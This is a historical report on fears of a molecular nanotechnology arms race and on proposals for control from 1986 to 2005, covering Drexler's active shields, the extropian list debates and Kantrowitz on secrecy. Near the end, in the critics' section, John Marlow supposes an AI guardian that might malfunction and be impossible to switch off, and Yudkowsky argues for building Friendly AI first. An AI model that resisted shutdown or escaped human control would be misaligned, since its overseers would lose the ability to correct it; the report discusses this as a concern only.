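# Nanotechnology arms-race fears and proposals for global control, 1986 to 2005

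## Molecular manufacturing and why people feared a race for it

Molecular manufacturing, or molecular nanotechnology, is a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules under programmed control. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea to a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Nobody has built such machines, but from 1986 to about 2005 a small circle of engineers, futurists and arms-control scholars argued over what would happen if somebody did. Drexler expected the machines to copy themselves and to make weapons as easily as anything else, and many in the circle feared that states would race to get them first.

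The idea has roots in a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman asked what people could do if they could arrange atoms one by one. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed a possible starting point, which was to design proteins, the large molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. Ventura (2026) points out in *Engines of Creation at 40* that every cell already builds things with molecular precision, so physics allows it. Drexler also claimed that engineers could go beyond the materials and designs that evolution produced.

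Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit offered a plainer picture in their popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991). They asked readers to imagine an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, then to shrink it a million times, until its parts and workpieces were the size of molecules, and speed it up a million times. Conventional industry cuts, grinds, bakes and sprays materials in bulk. Biotechnology is more precise, but it works by altering living things. The imagined factory would contain nothing alive, and the three writers stressed that it would be very unlike a cell because it would be rigid, specialised and programmed in advance.

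Drexler's scheme centred on the assembler, his term for a molecular machine that people could program to build almost anything, including copies of itself. Chemists ordinarily mix substances in a flask and rely on random collisions to bring the right molecules together. An assembler would instead carry one reactive molecule on the end of a tool, move it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and push until a bond formed. It would then pull back, leaving the molecule in place, and fetch the next. In this kind of chemistry, called mechanosynthesis, physical force would supply whatever energy the reaction needed, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their survey of machines that copy themselves. Because the sequence of moves determines the product, the same machine could make something else with a new program.

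Popular accounts made this into a box that could produce anything. Drexler used the phrase "universal assembler", but Freitas and Merkle found it only in a section heading of *Engines of Creation*, and in the same book Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Ventura distinguishes between molecules with moving parts, assemblers, factories, and factories that can reproduce themselves, which public discussion ran together. Achieving one of these does not mean achieving the next. A chip plant, for example, does not make chip plants. Later writers, including Drexler, replaced the free-roaming assembler with the nanofactory, a fixed and self-contained machine.

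In his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated that a single molecular manufacturing device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and that a system of such devices would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, lists these figures in its look at the field from about 2015. The machines do not exist, and scientists have never agreed on whether to believe the calculations.

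### Copying, and designing ahead

A replicator is any machine or organism that makes copies of itself. Suppose a machine takes one hour to build a copy, and each copy then does the same. There are two machines after the first hour, four after the second, and 2ⁿ after *n* hours. That makes 1,024 machines after ten hours and 16,777,216 after a day. A machine that could build only ordinary products, at a rate of one an hour, would have made 24 products in that day.

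The one-hour doubling time is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler estimated that a production system could double itself in under 10,000 seconds. At exactly 10,000 seconds, one factory would become about 400 in a day and about 160,000 in two. This growth would last only until the machines ran short of raw material, energy or room, which might happen early. But if the calculations were right, a single laboratory device would grow into an industrial base within days or weeks, which is why the circle paid far more attention to the first working assembler than to later ones.

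Drexler's second reason to expect suddenness was what he called design-ahead, the use of known science to design products before the tools to build them exist. An engineer who knows how strongly atoms bond can work out on a computer how a molecular gear would behave, years before anyone can make one. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit held that the science of forty years earlier was enough to conceive and analyse molecular nanotechnology, though not to build it.

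A new weapon normally goes through prototypes, trials and the slow setting up of a production line, which gives rivals time to notice and respond. With design-ahead, much of that work could be finished on a computer by the day the first assembler ran, and rivals would have seen no tests because there would have been nothing to test. But untested designs tend to have faults, and it is hard to say how far simulation could remove them beforehand.

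### Two meanings of one word

Writers use "nanotechnology" in different senses. According to a review of Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab, Drexler coined the word for engineering at the atomic scale, although a 1974 Japanese paper had already used "nano-technology" in a quite different sense. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had applied it to manufacturing accurate to a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre.

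Governments then used the word "nanotechnology" more broadly than either man had. In official use it covers fine particles, coatings, the shrinking features of computer chips and the microscopes that can image single atoms. Open Philanthropy gives carbon nanotubes as an example of something that fits the official meaning but not Drexler's, because they are small and useful but do not let anyone program the manufacture of a large object. The United States budget for 2015 gave more than $1.5 billion to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards molecular manufacturing in it. A state that spends heavily on "nanotechnology" is therefore not necessarily racing towards assemblers. Drexler came to prefer the phrase "atomically precise manufacturing".

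Experiments in molecular manufacturing now involve a few atoms at a time. In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed 18 carbon atoms in an X on a silicon surface at four degrees above absolute zero. Their success rates ranged from 84 to 97 per cent, depending on the kind of step. In June Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), at the same company, reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that they had removed about ten silicon atoms one after another. This is Drexler's basic operation, performed with a laboratory microscope, but Ventura still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

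The feasibility of the rest is still disputed, as it was when the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley told Drexler that assemblers could not work. Most of the people discussed in this report thought it likely enough to plan for.

### Accident, misuse and race

Their oldest fear was an accident. Freitas and Merkle found writers worrying about self-copying machines escaping control in every decade from the 1910s onwards. In a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick, automatic factories keep consuming the Earth's minerals after a war because nobody can tell them to stop. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson said he expected such machines within the next century and thought they could end economic scarcity, but warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

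In Drexler's version, known as gray goo, uncontrolled replicators consume the living world to make more of themselves. Bacteria also double quickly, but they do not overrun the world because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. An engineered replicator might escape those checks if it were tougher than any bacterium and could feed on almost any living matter, because nothing in nature would have evolved to stop it.

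Such a replicator would be hard to make by accident. One that runs on purified chemicals inside a factory would stop working outdoors. To survive there, it would have to find raw materials, break them down and draw energy from them, and someone would have to design those abilities. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that this was why gray goo could not come about by accident. He and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research and advocacy group, both came to regard other dangers as more likely and more urgent. Phoenix still thought someone would probably try to make gray goo eventually.

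Another fear was about deliberate misuse. A group with a single factory that could make more factories would not need an arms industry. Open Philanthropy guessed that the worrying products would include new types of drone and uranium-enrichment centrifuges that were much easier to make than present ones. The raw materials would be common and the manufacturing base extremely small, so it would be harder to keep dangerous weapons out of private hands by the usual methods of controlling a rare ingredient or spotting a large plant. It is less clear how small the group could be. Someone would still have to design the weapon or steal the design, and nobody in the period could say how much skill that would take once the factory was cheap.

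Self-copying machines could also turn a state's small head start into an enormous lead. If two states had machines that doubled in number every hour, and one started a day after the other, the leader would have nearly 17 million times as many machines as its rival for as long as both kept growing at that pace. The lead would shrink only when the leader began to run out of materials or energy. Real states would hardly be so evenly matched or grow so smoothly, but a government that found the example even roughly right would have a strong motive to hurry and to suspect that its rival was hurrying too.

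Drexler made a related point decades later, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He observed that competitors in nuclear weapons, satellites or stealth aircraft have typically reached the same threshold years apart. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, and in those four years the Americans built a modest stock of bombs by slow and expensive means. If production doubled in hours, a gap of four years, or even four months, might have very different consequences. Hanson reads Drexler as worried about sudden and very large imbalances of military power.

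Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that there could be an arms race, or that one nation might use force to stop another from getting the technology. Such an attack could start a war before anyone had an assembler. Much of the risk depends on warning time. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a sudden jump in dangerous abilities was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field, unless some state ran a secret programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was.

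The debate went on so long in large part because the three fears lead to conflicting policies. Someone who mainly fears an accident will want developers to slow down and take care, while someone who fears losing a race will be tempted to skip precautions. Fear of terrorists is a reason to keep the technology in few hands, but a rival state would find such a monopoly most alarming.

### The people, and the Cold War

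Drexler and Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* was published. They wanted it to prepare the public for nanotechnology and work towards its safe use. The institute says Drexler is no longer associated with it. During the 1990s its members were among the few people discussing how to regulate replicators, and Freitas and Merkle, who wrote the survey, took part in those discussions. Both are also listed as authors on the 2026 papers from Ottawa.

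The hostile *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) says that *Engines of Creation* reads like a manifesto and calls Drexler's admirers a "cult". The article also traces them back to a Nanotechnology Study Group whose members had discussed what would happen if "nanorobots got out of control". The enthusiasts therefore had this worry from early on and did not get it from their opponents.

Many of those enthusiasts were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to extend human life and abilities. The best organised in the early 1990s were the extropians. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. The movement was largely libertarian, and its stated principles included "spontaneous order", the view that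 good arrangements arise without anyone imposing them. Its mailing list also attracted people who did not consider themselves members. Hanson and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg were regulars in these circles in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was meant to include all political views and be more academically respectable.

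Transhumanists' hopes for molecular manufacturing shaped how they argued about its dangers. They looked to it for cures for disease and ageing, cheap space travel and even the revival of people frozen after death. Abandoning the technology would have meant giving up these hopes, but handing it to a government or a single world authority went against the politics of many of them. The physicists and arms-control scholars who joined the argument from the later 1990s mostly did not share these hopes and were less suspicious of treaties.

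The first proposals date from the Cold War. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them, and three years earlier President Reagan had called for a defence that could shoot down missiles in flight. Readers of *Engines of Creation* already understood that two hostile powers might race for a weapon and that each would assume the worst about the other's research. Assuming such a rivalry, Drexler wanted the democracies to reach the assembler first and then build active shields, automated defences that would destroy dangerous replicators or weapons and threaten no one.

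## Drexler's 1986 plan for a democratic lead and active shields

Drexler laid out this plan in two chapters of *Engines of Creation*. He assumed that somebody would build assemblers, because doctors, manufacturers and armies would all want what the machines could make. He called whoever built them first the leading force, and because assemblers would have such military value, he expected it to be an organisation controlled by one or more governments. He then asked readers in the democracies to suppose that they could set its policy.

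Before presenting his own plan, Drexler considered seven other strategies. He thought each would fail on its own, but he kept parts of most of them.

### Trying to stop

The simplest option was personal restraint, meaning that scientists who feared the technology could refuse to work on it. Others would carry on without them, and Drexler spent only a few lines on the idea.

Local suppression would go further, since activists might persuade a city, a country or an alliance to outlaw the research. Drexler argued that such campaigns could win only where the public has some influence over its government, so at most they would hand the lead to a more repressive state. He saw some case for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because although they can wreck a country, they can't be used to govern it, and its people can still resist an occupier. But a state with assemblers and advanced artificial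 intelligence could rule or kill a population however bravely it resisted. He also worried that these campaigns would set activists and concerned researchers against each other.

Drexler found a verified worldwide ban more promising, but he had two objections to it. The first was that the research has no natural stopping point. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, which makes nuclear work distinct enough from other industry for a treaty to define. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to artificial intelligence. Each step would bring medical, economic or military benefits, so negotiators would struggle to agree on where to stop.

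He also objected that inspectors could not enforce a line even if they had one. Reactors and missiles are large, so inspectors who overlook a few have still limited the size, and therefore the strength, of any hidden force. But dangerous replicators would be microscopic, and software has no physical bulk. Nobody could rule out that some laboratory, or eventually some hobbyist in a basement, was close to a decisive breakthrough.

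The history of germ weapons bears on both points. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans work according to its purpose, because there is no natural line between peaceful and military work. The same culture may be legal in a vaccine plant and illegal in a weapons plant. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Drexler's point about inspection therefore looks stronger than his point about definition, though it applies best to finished replicators. Building the first assembler would probably take many people years of work with specialised instruments, which outsiders would be more likely to notice.

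The last way to stop the research was force. Threats would not be enough because nobody could verify compliance, so one power would have to conquer and occupy the others, including some with nuclear weapons. The conqueror would then have overwhelming strength and would have shown it was ready to use it. Everyone else would have to trust it to leave the technology alone and to watch the whole world forever. If its attention lapsed, the danger would emerge without anyone having been free to work on defences.

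Drexler thought opponents of the technology could help more by pressing to delay particular developments until defences were ready than by trying to halt everything.

### Going ahead, alone or together

The opposite course was an all-out effort by the democracies. Drexler doubted they could keep it secret, because too many people would have to work on it for too many years. Soviet intelligence would hear of the project and suspect a decisive weapon, perhaps a programmable germ. Soviet leaders might then attack while they still could.

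A balance of power looked safer because it had kept a kind of peace for forty years. During that time, one superpower could fall several years behind in some technology and still keep a rough military balance. Drexler thought that with fast replicators or advanced artificial intelligence, a lag of a single day might be fatal. For replicators, this is because their numbers double repeatedly.

One way to keep the two sides level would be to develop the technology jointly with the Soviet Union. Drexler admitted the difficulties but argued that cooperation might be easier to arrange than arms control. Arms negotiators try to hinder each other and argue over the meaning of words in two languages, while engineers on a joint project want the same result and can discuss it in mathematics and diagrams. A joint project also makes fewer domestic enemies, because it creates work at home instead of closing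 programmes down. He pointed to the joint American and Soviet space mission of the mid-1970s as evidence that such cooperation was possible. He also noted that any believable ban on nanotechnology would require each side's experts to work constantly inside the other's laboratories, and that two governments able to agree to that could probably agree to cooperate.

Yet equal strength would not make either side safe. Drexler compared the two sides to evenly matched gunmen with weapons drawn, either of whom could remove the threat by shooting first. Joint development might leave both sides with terrible weapons and no defence. It would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

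### Buying time

Drexler planned to use a democratic lead to gain time to build defences. He considered the cooperating democracies the leading force in 1986 because together they led in software and biotechnology. He wanted them to keep a lead wide enough to let them be cautious, because a leader that expected to lose the race might panic.

The leading force would begin by making its own replicators harmless. It could keep them behind several walls or in laboratories in space, fit them with counters that stopped them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on artificial "vitamins" not found outdoors. It could also give them spare copies of their instructions, so that errors would not build up and allow them to evolve. Freitas and Merkle credit *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of such safeguards for molecular replicators.

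Drexler thought theft and imitation would be harder to prevent than accidents because they involve intelligent opponents. He proposed to weaken the motive for both by giving people most of what they wanted. The leading force would issue limited assemblers, which would make only the products they were programmed to make and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. A household could have one that made furniture or computers. Limited assemblers could not make nuclear weapons or free-living replicators unless programmed to, and users would lack the special tools needed to reprogram them.

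Drexler designed the sealed assembler laboratory for scientists and inventors, who would need more freedom than that. It would be a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. The workspace at its centre would be no wider than a human hair but have room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a strong diamond shell and a small demolition charge would surround the workspace. If anyone tried to break in, or anything inside began to get out, the sensors would fire the charge and destroy the contents. Only power and information would pass through the walls, so a user could build anything inside, including a dangerous replicator, and take out only the knowledge of how it behaved.

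Drexler meant sealed laboratories and limited assemblers to work together. Someone might design a new medical machine in a sealed laboratory and submit it for public review. If it passed, the authorities would program limited assemblers to make it. The pause between invention and release would give other people a chance to find faults.

The leading force would also hide how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler expected engineers to build them using cruder machines, probably made from proteins, which would be obsolete once the assemblers worked. The developers could then destroy the protein designs without slowing their own progress. They could also divide the work so that no one knew more than a small part of the method. Anyone who wanted an unrestricted assembler would have to repeat the whole development process.

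Drexler called these delaying tactics. He expected other groups to succeed eventually, and thought only police surveillance on a totalitarian scale could stop them indefinitely. He considered such surveillance about as dangerous as the threat it would prevent. In his 2024 essay *Security without dystopia*, he was still looking for ways to detect specific threats without watching everyone.

Drexler wanted the democracies to keep the initiative while appearing as unthreatening as possible to the Soviet Union. The institutions in charge would be as open as their task allowed and very slow to change their aims, so that even an opponent might come to rely on them. He also proposed inviting the Soviets to take part. If they accepted, they would have a public stake in success, and even if they refused, the offer might reassure them a little. But he thought the democracies could probably manage without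 Soviet help if they were strong and left every government in control of its own territory.

### How a shield would work

The delay was meant to allow time to build active shields. Drexler wanted something closer to the white blood cells of the immune system than to a fixed wall, which gives an attacker time to find a way through. Small machines throughout the environment would recognise and destroy dangerous replicators before they could multiply. The Foresight Institute defines an active shield as having "built-in constraints to limit or prevent its offensive use".

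Drexler explained those constraints with an example from space, which readers in 1986 would have connected with President Reagan's missile defence programme. Almost any weapon that can destroy missiles can also destroy an opponent's satellites. Drexler imagined an automatic system that would detect a launch, assess whether it looked like an attempted first strike and fire only if thousands of missiles were in flight. Such a system could not enforce a blockade or attack single targets. Its builders could make it unable to tell the two sides apart and keep it out of the generals' daily control. He compared it to "a sea or a mountain range in earlier wars", which protected both sides. Foreign inspectors could check the key designs and components to see what the system would and would not do.

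A rule that treats both sides alike may still hurt one of them more. If the democracies had assembler-built weapons and the Soviet Union still relied on missiles, an impartial defence against mass launches would take away the main Soviet deterrent but leave the newer weapons untouched. The system's builders would also know its blind spots better than any visiting inspector. Drexler wrote that these issues were complex and that shields might not be practical before assemblers arrived.

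A shield against replicators would have to handle threats that nobody had yet invented. To find them, Drexler proposed a contest in which engineers, hobbyists and automatic design programs would build attackers and defenders inside sealed laboratories and set them against each other, with almost no rules except the laws of nature. He described this as running both sides of an arms race "on a laboratory scale". Promising shields would then go on to trials in Earth-like environments in space.

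Drexler's argument that defence could win rested mainly on biology. Cells use molecular machines to cut up invading viruses, which are molecular machines themselves, and white blood cells hunt invading bacteria. In more than a billion years, attackers have not gained a permanent advantage. He attributed this to the general advantages of defenders, who fight on familiar ground with prepared positions and stored supplies. Once an immune system recognises a germ, it can also call on the resources of the whole body.

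Drexler expected artificial intelligence to add to these advantages. If automatic engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they could do a million years of human design work in one year. The leading force could then study possible threats so thoroughly that an outsider using ordinary methods would find nothing new.

The biological argument shows that physics does not rule out a defence, but it gives less reason to expect that a particular shield will work. Immune systems often fail, as Drexler acknowledged, and life has survived partly because a plague usually leaves survivors who can recover. A replicator that consumed the biosphere would leave nobody to learn from the failure. Immune systems also had a very long time to adapt to pathogens. Drexler's million years of design were supposed to make up for that, but they depended on a second technology that did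 not exist in 1986 either.

### The gap before the shields, and the leader's promise

Drexler acknowledged that the plan's worst problem was the period when dangerous replicators would be possible but shields would not yet be ready. Shields would need hardware that only assemblers could build, and by the time assemblers existed, dangerous replicators would already be possible. Shields would also take longer to design, because a destructive replicator would be simpler than a machine able to stop every such replicator, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Designing shields on computers in advance would shorten the dangerous period but not eliminate it. To survive until the shields were ready, Drexler proposed limited assemblers, sealed laboratories and secrecy, but he could not say how long that would be.

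The shields also had to be strong enough for their task, and Drexler's explanation of how they could be conflicts with the plan's promise to threaten no one. He conceded that he could not predict the winner of an open-ended arms race between two powers with replicating assemblers. He expected no such race, because the leading force would for a while have an overwhelming military advantage. If it doubted that it would win a race, it would probably use that advantage to make sure that no opponent caught up. The shields would then face only what somebody could gather in secret inside the protected territory, much as a police force faces criminals rather than an invading army.

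That passage would alarm a rival government, which would learn that the leader intended to defend everyone impartially but would probably also act to keep it permanently behind. Drexler had said the democracies should leave each government in control of its own territory. But a large country could build replicators on a large scale within its borders, and stopping it might require the leader to act there. His rejection of a worldwide ban makes the difficulty worse. If inspectors cannot find microscopic replicators or hidden software, the leading force could not easily tell whether a rival was catching up, and might have to assume that it was.

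The leader would arguably need to prevent only large rival programmes, which are easier to see, and could leave the small ones to the shields. But one group of states would still decide what the others may build. Drexler had rejected a secret unilateral race partly because the Soviet Union might attack out of fear. His own plan would reduce that fear through openness and an invitation to cooperate, but it would not remove the lead that caused the fear.

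### Later critics of the shields

Members of the extropian mailing list had argued since at least 1997 about whether shields should be private or global. When several of them returned to the subject in January 2001, the writer John Marlow objected to giving a machine control of the most powerful weapons. In a message on *Active Shields*, Marlow (2001) said he understood Drexler to mean that an artificial intelligence would keep the peace using weapons superior to anyone else's. He quoted Drexler's line about "the equivalent of a million-year lead in technology" and argued that a shield without superior weapons would be useless.

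Michael Butler (2001), replying in the same thread, doubted this reading. Drexler had written of "AI systems" in the plural, and Butler was not sure that the million-year lead referred to an advantage over the shield's targets. He added that a system that was merely smart enough might be much safer than one that was too smart. Drexler needed extremely fast automatic engineering to design the shields, but the finished shield might follow fairly simple rules, as his missile defence did. Marlow's objection applies most strongly to a shield that has to make broad judgements about unfamiliar threats. But Drexler also wanted protection against every physically possible threat, and it is hard to see how simple rules could provide that.

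In another message, Marlow (2001) listed three worries about an artificial guardian. It might behave too much like the humans who programmed it, especially if soldiers had interfered with it. It might malfunction and be impossible to switch off. Or its thinking might be so alien that nobody could predict what it would do from day to day. The computer scientist Bill Joy had raised a related fear in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), that a shield could attack the biosphere.

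Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, distrusted shields for a different reason. He wrote that offence had overpowered defence ever since the intercontinental missile (Yudkowsky, 2001). He argued that nanotechnology would increase the imbalance and remove the conditions that had so far prevented nuclear war, and he saw no way to develop it without a short war. The following year he added that a perfect shield would also have to stop fusion weapons built by the attacking machines. Another list member, writing as Technotranscendence (2002), replied in the thread *Army nanotech and scifi* that the balance between offence and defence did not matter if nobody developed adequate defences.

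Yudkowsky concluded that artificial intelligence should come first. In his view, humanity would have to face intelligence greater than its own sooner or later. If nanotechnology arrived first, people would have to survive two dangers, because "a successful active shield can't build a Friendly AI", by which he meant a machine intelligence that is reliably benevolent. If a friendly intelligence arrived first, it could help with nanotechnology. He put humanity's chance of survival as a product:

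P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(its first builders succeed)

If each of these probabilities were one half, the chance of survival would be one in eight. Yudkowsky gave no figures, and the formula leaves out any chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first. Drexler's plan was meant to provide that chance, so the formula restates Yudkowsky's pessimism about shields without adding evidence for it. His historical claim is better evidence, though it concerns missile defences, which a nation cannot spread through its surroundings in advance.

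List members also discussed a defence that would not need nanomachines. In an exchange that Marlow (2001) quoted, Robert Bradbury considered satellites that would look for hot spots where replicators were multiplying and sterilise the area with neutrons or other radiation. Engineers might be able to build such satellites before anyone had an assembler, which would ease Drexler's problem of timing. Butler asked how far a malicious builder could get ahead of responsible people working on the same technology, and called the question crucial but did not know how to estimate the answer.

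Three years later John Robert Marlow, apparently the same man, published a thriller called *Nano* with an appendix about defences. In *The Superswarm Option*, Marlow (2004) called Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal" but admitted he had been troubled that he had nothing better to offer. He reviewed the ways to stop an outbreak after it had started. He argued that nuclear weapons would arrive too late, might scatter surviving replicators on the blast wave and would be little use against those deep in the ocean or underground. He concluded that defenders would have to be in place everywhere before an outbreak began.

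Marlow proposed covering the planet with a "superswarm" of machines that would take apart hostile replicators and copy themselves when they needed reinforcements. Each machine would continually signal that all was well. If an attacker destroyed some of them or jammed their signals, their neighbours would detect the silence and converge from all sides. Roving scouts would report in person at changing places, so a missing or false scout would reveal an attack. The swarm would have no central command, so an enemy could not capture it all at once. Healthy parts could attack any part that went wrong. Marlow considered it an advantage that the plan did not require an infallible machine intelligence.

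Marlow's swarm is in most respects Drexler's immune system without the command structure, and it has the same weakness in timing, since Marlow admitted that it could not exist before the threat did. He suggested putting the first laboratories at remote sites with built-in fusion warheads that would explode if anything escaped. He also admitted that nothing could stop the swarm if it went wrong on a large scale, because it would already be everywhere. He was confident that it would always beat an attacker, but this assumes that it could recognise hostile machines disguised as friendly ones, which may be the hardest part of the problem. Interest in avoiding a single controller continued after his proposal, and the Foresight Institute later wrote of "multipolar active shields" in *Defend Against Physical Threats*.

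### Kantrowitz on secrecy

Drexler wanted open institutions, but he also wanted the leading force to hide how it had made the first assemblers. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, one of Foresight's founding advisers, made the circle's fullest argument against relying on secrecy. He had supported Drexler's ideas since the late 1970s, when Drexler was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Foresight's obituary, *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor*, the "fact forums" in *Engines of Creation* grew out of Kantrowitz's proposal for a science court, where experts would publicly debate disputed technical facts.

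Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that in a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries do, even though publishing research also helps them. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information people need for public decisions. He took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that openness should be a democracy's best weapon.

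Kantrowitz began by explaining that science corrects itself when researchers try out unexpected ideas and discard the ones that fail. In a secret project, a newcomer with a strange idea rarely gets a hearing within the hierarchy because they cannot win support outside it. Kantrowitz also separated ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons to protect. Critics in open science can attack a cherished error in journals and meetings, but in a secret project the dispute turns into office politics and the stronger faction wins.

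Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy corrupts officials over time. They learn to use classification to hide waste, defeat a rival agency or advance their own careers, and others copy them when it works. He found a guide to these abuses in President Reagan's order on classified information, which forbade officials to use secrecy to conceal crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. Because the habit spreads slowly, he argued, a new organisation can keep secrets for a short time without much harm. He explained the secret scientific successes of the Second World War this way, and believed that the results would have been very different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed system of secrecy.

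Kantrowitz's most telling example was cryptography. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had objected to open research by a small number of mathematicians. It feared that their work would alert other countries to weaknesses in their codes and lead them to codes the agency could not break. Kantrowitz pointed out that the agency evidently expected a few people working in the open to find things that the best secret programmes abroad would miss, and that the agency's own secret work might miss such things too.

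He wanted some details kept secret, such as the design of a particular decoy in missile defence, because an enemy who knew it could pick out the real warheads. But he thought the basic science of telling decoys from warheads should be open, so that outside critics could judge whether the system would work. He proposed low-cost academic programmes with no connection to the secret ones. At the end of the essay he extended the case to artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and Drexler's assemblers, all of which might have military uses as important as nuclear weapons. Satellites and treaties had given the superpowers enough openness to live with nuclear weapons, and he thought the newer technologies would require much more.

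Some of his evidence is thin. He observed that technology had advanced fastest in the open societies of western Europe and America, but those societies also had wealth, markets and universities, and he did not try to separate the effects of these from the effect of openness. He warned readers that researchers are biased towards openness because their livelihoods depend on publishing. A later commentary, *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, notes that he presented the essay as a narrow attack on secrecy in technology, but many of his arguments apply more widely.

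Applied to Drexler's plan, Kantrowitz's essay gives some support to a short period of secrecy around the first assembler, but it counts against letting an organisation guard the secret for decades while also designing the shields. Such an organisation would probably protect its own mistakes, and a mistake in a shield could kill everyone. Kantrowitz was comparing rival states, however, and his argument does not settle what to do about a small group that could build a weapon from a published method. Drexler's sealed laboratories were a partial answer, because thousands of outsiders could test the shields without learning how to build an unrestricted assembler.

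### The plan after the Cold War

By 1991 the Soviet Union was losing its hold on eastern Europe and no longer looked like the obvious rival. In *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit put more weight on regulation and on cooperation among the industrial democracies. The two main questions in their safety chapter, online as the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, were whether fallible people of goodwill could use nanotechnology without doing great harm and whether the world could keep the peace. They answered the first with a clear yes and the second with "an apprehensive maybe".

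They were confident of avoiding accidents because nobody would accidentally build a replicator that could survive in the wild. Building one on purpose and trusting a built-in clock to stop it would be like wiring a house with dynamite and relying on the safety catch. They proposed the rule "Never make a replicator that can use an abundant natural compound as fuel."

The three writers worried far more about weapons. A state with molecular manufacturing could go from a working prototype to mass production in days, so an arms race might give nobody time to react. They hoped governments would prevent one by doing research together, which would let each side see what the other was doing. Drexler had earlier made the same case for working with the Soviet Union. International relations had since improved, but the three still said that such an arrangement was neither easy nor likely.

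They did not regard terrorism as an immediate concern. They noted that nerve gas was fairly simple to make, yet no terrorist had used it or anything like it to destroy a city. Four years later, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed far fewer people than a state could have, which fits their view that governments were the greater danger, but it also showed that a small group was willing to use such a weapon in a city.

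For the longer term, they wanted rules that divided nanomachines into two classes. Experimental devices would be confined to sealed laboratories. Approved products would have passed inspection, and anyone could get them from limited assemblers for little more than a royalty to the designer. Neither the products nor the assemblers would be able to copy themselves. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, told them that self-replication was the ability that needed regulating and that ordinary laws were enough for other devices.

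The sealed laboratory had by now become a service people could use remotely. A researcher in Texas might run experiments in a laboratory in Maine, which would keep the work confidential and be accountable to regulators for letting out only information. The Foresight Institute's text of the chapter also explains why the walls should hold. To a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, a centimetre of wall is like several kilometres to a person, and a spark of static electricity is enough to burn up the machine.

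The three writers wanted rules loose enough that honest researchers would have no reason to break them, so that anyone working outside the sealed laboratories would stand out. They quoted James Bennett, an entrepreneur and policy commentator, who wanted controls that would stop the power-hungry without "creating an overbearing international regime". They also saw a danger in surveillance, since cheap manufacturing would make the equipment for it cheap. They still expected someone to evade the rules eventually, so regulation was meant to allow time to develop protective systems, which they called by far the greatest challenge in the book.

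The next chapter, online at the Foresight Institute as *Policy and Prospects*, told four stories about how assemblers might arrive. In one, a deliberately absurd tale of unlimited enthusiasm, everybody joins in and a military laboratory builds a replicator that eats everything. In another, environmentalists, disarmament campaigners, unions and threatened industries persuade the democracies to outlaw nanotechnology, but researchers have already published the basic methods. Governments that have heard so much about the military uses then start secret programmes, and so do extremists. *Policy and Prospects* pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread from one country to a second in 49 months and to three more in the following fifteen years, although each bomb needed large amounts of exotic material. Assemblers would need nothing so rare. A student had already built a scanning tunnelling microscope,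 an instrument that can image single atoms, for a high-school science fair.

In the hopeful story, several countries develop assemblers at about the same time and openly publish their results. Secret military programmes fall behind because their scientists cannot talk freely, as Kantrowitz would have predicted. The leaders who take the technology most seriously see that it could end conflicts over scarce resources, and they look for common solutions. But the democracies share the technology only among themselves, and they tighten Cold War export controls against the remaining dictatorships. The three writers did not explain why an excluded state would accept this more calmly than the Soviet Union would have accepted Drexler's original plan.

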